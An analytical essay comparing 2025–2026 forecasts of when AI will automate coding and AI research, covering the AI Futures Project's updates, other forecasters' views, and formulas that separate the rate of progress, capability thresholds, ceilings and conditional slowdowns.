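Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Since he gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2085, his p can't have been above 10%. If F has the same bell-curve shape as in the table, his three percentiles fit a p of 8% or 9%. Setting p to zero would then make the median about nine months earlier and move the 90th percentile from 2085 to about 2049.

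Lifland started from the AI Futures Model, which with his parameters gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved both dates later to account for factors outside the model, including data. The model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, but he guessed that they might lag where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. Because data are an input, a lag would lower the rate of progress.

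The other was unknown mistakes, which could be about the rate, the threshold or a ceiling. He had made the same allowance for the AI 2027 model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and he thought the later date had held up better.

His adjustment lengthened the wait until his median date by about 30% and the wait until his 90th percentile date by more than 60%. Slower growth alone would have lengthened both by the same percentage and put the 90th percentile in the early 2070s. His adjustment was therefore closer to adding a small chance that progress stalls for decades, although he didn't describe it as a ceiling.

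The August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues allow the same comparison across three forecasters who use a single model. Each of the last two columns gives the ratio of two waiting times, both measured from the date of the forecast.

| Forecast for the Automated Coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median wait ÷ 10th | 90th wait ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 | 4 | 9 |
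| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 4 | 13 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 6 | 10 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 | 3 |

Kokotajlo's two ratios are equal, as uncertainty about the rate alone would make them. Lifland's late tail is much longer than his early one. Between December and August, his median wait roughly halved, but his 90th-percentile wait fell by only a quarter. The evidence from those eight months was about the rate of progress, and it left most of his late tail in place.

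Halstead's adjustment resembles the formula at first. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and, as AI Futures Project reports, cut the figures to 60% and 80%. That is close to multiplying F by 0.87, which implies a p of about 13%. But he also gave 90% by 2050, so most of the probability he removed comes back within 15 years. A better formula for this kind of doubt adds a second distribution:

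$$P(t)=(1-p)\,F(t)+p\,G(t)$$

Here G(t) is the chance of arrival by time t if current methods stall and researchers have to find new ones. A ceiling on current methods then delays the milestone without ruling it out, and the forecast has a median as long as G eventually reaches 100%.

### Four updates in a year

The AI Futures Project published its reasons each time it changed its forecast dates, so those reasons can be sorted. The medians below are for the Automated Coder milestone, except in November, when the project forecast a later and harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

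| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons about the rate | Reasons about the threshold | Reasons about a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | Early automation speeds up research less than AI 2027 assumed | Minor | None |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizon doubles faster | Kokotajlo requires a shorter horizon | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Events track AI 2027 at about 75% of its speed | Uplift and revenue join the time horizon | Halstead's worry about epistemics and alignment |
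| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold | None | None |

The December model moved the project's dates later than AI 2027 had put them. Kokotajlo intuitively expected faster progress than the new model predicted, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. The next three updates all moved back toward his intuition.

In April, AI Futures Project revised both the rate of progress and the capability threshold in its forecasts. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

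In a simple exponential extrapolation from the 42-minute 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, Kokotajlo's threshold is reached roughly 20 months earlier with the faster doubling time alone, and roughly nine months earlier with the lower threshold alone. His published median moved by about a year and a half. The lower threshold was also easier to dispute, since it came from a judgement about one model, while METR's new task suite and several new models all supported a faster rate.

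The project also gave a little weight to the opinions of AI company researchers whom the modellers respect. These researchers had repeated their predictions of early automation when they could have backed away from them.

In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three anchors agreed. He also compared his date with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his date a month earlier after this comparison.

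Three months later, METR's evidence of a 1.7-fold speed-up, which was very unlikely under the model, made that confidence look misplaced. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's around 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

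They reached 2027 by several routes:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, with no further speed-up, gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, extended in the same way, gave late 2027.
- The growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index gave July or December 2027.
- Self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028, the latest of the dates.

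They also ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median was later, because the speed-up had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

The filter is a sensible way to use the new evidence, but the runs it keeps are ones the modellers had thought very unlikely, and a model with a structural mistake can match one number for the wrong reason. The filter also treats 1.7 as known, though METR's range for the total speed-up went as low as 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of a speed-up that small, its share would be only 1.24-fold, and the November update would have had much less to explain.

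All of these methods extend a rate of progress to a level that forecasters assume AI can reach. In four updates, they never changed a median in response to evidence of a ceiling.

### Other forecasters

The blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. thezvi mainly criticized how people update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so a forecaster who believed them should have updated earlier and had less to change in November. This is a fair test of consistency, although an outside check is useful when the companies have an interest in the answer. In the weekly news post *AI #194*, thezvi advised readers to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

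Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI down. This estimate covers only the early part of his distribution. His median could be in 2027 or well into the 2030s, so the estimate is weak evidence of how he weighs ceilings.

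Over three months in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which he would earlier have put "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this partly on measured rates of progress. Besides METR's study, he cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of AI use a day during the summer.

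Patel's other reason is that, although he still sees a ceiling for today's methods, he thinks the ability to improve AI lies below it. He has long argued that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness, and he still thinks so. But he now thinks this weakness matters less for AI research, where results are often easy to check. He expects narrow AI to automate that research and then remove its own general weaknesses.

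Cindy Wu objected on X that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without cheating, which takes data and test environments. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* by pointing to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

He also described a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data, mainly from improved filtering and synthetic data, explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. Patel takes this as good news for automation, since AI researchers do this work without expertise in other subjects. But it strengthens Lifland's worry about data, because if AI is poor at improving data, progress from what has been its largest source will slow.

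According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether AI will set off an intelligence explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Their timelines make them seem much further apart than they are. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

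The gap in dates follows from the formula with two distributions. Let w be the chance of an explosion before 2029, and treat AI better than any expert as full automation. After 2029,

$$P(t)=w+(1-w)\,G(t)$$

where G now covers the slower case. If w is 20%, a median of 2040 means that G reaches 37.5% by then. Someone who accepted Erdil's whole view of the slower case but raised w to 51% would have a median before 2029, more than a decade earlier. The two men agreed that the difference in probability wasn't huge. A reader who compares only their medians would think they had almost nothing in common.

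Kokotajlo also expects the limits of today's methods to "melt away" once research is automated. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will provide an early test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### Why experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of these models to their parameters "extreme". Modest changes to the estimates behind biological anchors move the forecast date by decades. The results of Tom Davidson's model depend mostly on two uncertain parameters: the rate at which AI automates research tasks and the ceiling on that automation. Nobody has independently replicated or systematically stress-tested either model.

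The RAND review also identifies three questions on which experts disagree. The first, whether scaling up today's methods is enough to reach human-level AI, concerns the ceiling. The second, how fast AI improves after that, concerns the rate. The third is how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remains when people share definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

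One version of the dispute over the ceiling bears directly on Kokotajlo and Patel. Some sceptics think current systems can neither match people nor invent the methods that would let them. If so, faster AI research wouldn't remove the ceiling, and people would still have to find the next approach. The researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, has said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond that. His doubts about current methods thus affect the tail of his forecast more than its centre, as in the formula.

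RAND based its three questions on its own reading of the debate, and there is little direct evidence from experts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have minds, lists considerations that participants said had shaped their answers, including the current pace of AI progress, whether the current paradigm will plateau soon, and an expectation that human-level AI will arrive "either soon or not for a long time". That last view is a forecast with two humps, so f is small near the median and the median is a poor summary. The list doesn't show how many people gave each reason or how much weight it carried, and participants were answering a question about digital minds, not transformative AI.

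Surveys that ask for dates suggest that experts have mostly underestimated the rate of progress. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for a less demanding version of general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. Patel notes that AI solved one in 2026. Such surveys are noisy, however, because rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

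### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many of these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI. AI Futures Project adopted this condition in August. Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for government intervention, but the modellers hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none. Part of the late tail in older forecasts may therefore reflect possible government intervention, and nobody can separate that part out now. The November update and Christiano's one-in-three chance are both conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

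To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, a reader needs the chance s of a slowdown and a forecast for that case:

$$P_{\text{actual}}(t)=(1-s)\,P(t)+s\,P_{\text{slow}}(t)$$

A forecaster who gives a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents arrival by then, should publish an overall chance of 41%. The modellers say they aim to inform readers about what is technically possible, and they also call for a pause, so they have reason to report the two numbers separately. A newspaper that prints the conditional date without the condition makes them seem to expect the milestone sooner than they do.

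The condition also affects what a forecaster should learn if a date passes. Suppose nobody slows AI down and the milestone hasn't arrived by time t. The chance that a ceiling blocks it then rises from p to

$$p'=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,F(t)}$$

If transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster with p at 10% who had put F at 30% by that date would raise p to 14%, and one who had put F at 60% would raise p to 22%. If it had not arrived by the end of 2029 and F had been 90% by then, p would rise from 10% to 53%, and the forecast would no longer have a median arrival date.

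The formula holds F fixed, but a forecaster who misses by that much should also suspect the assumed rate. If progress is still exponential but slower than expected, most of the miss is due to an error in F. If progress has visibly levelled off, a ceiling explains more of the miss. If companies or governments pause AI before the date, the forecaster should leave p roughly unchanged, because the pause already explains the miss.
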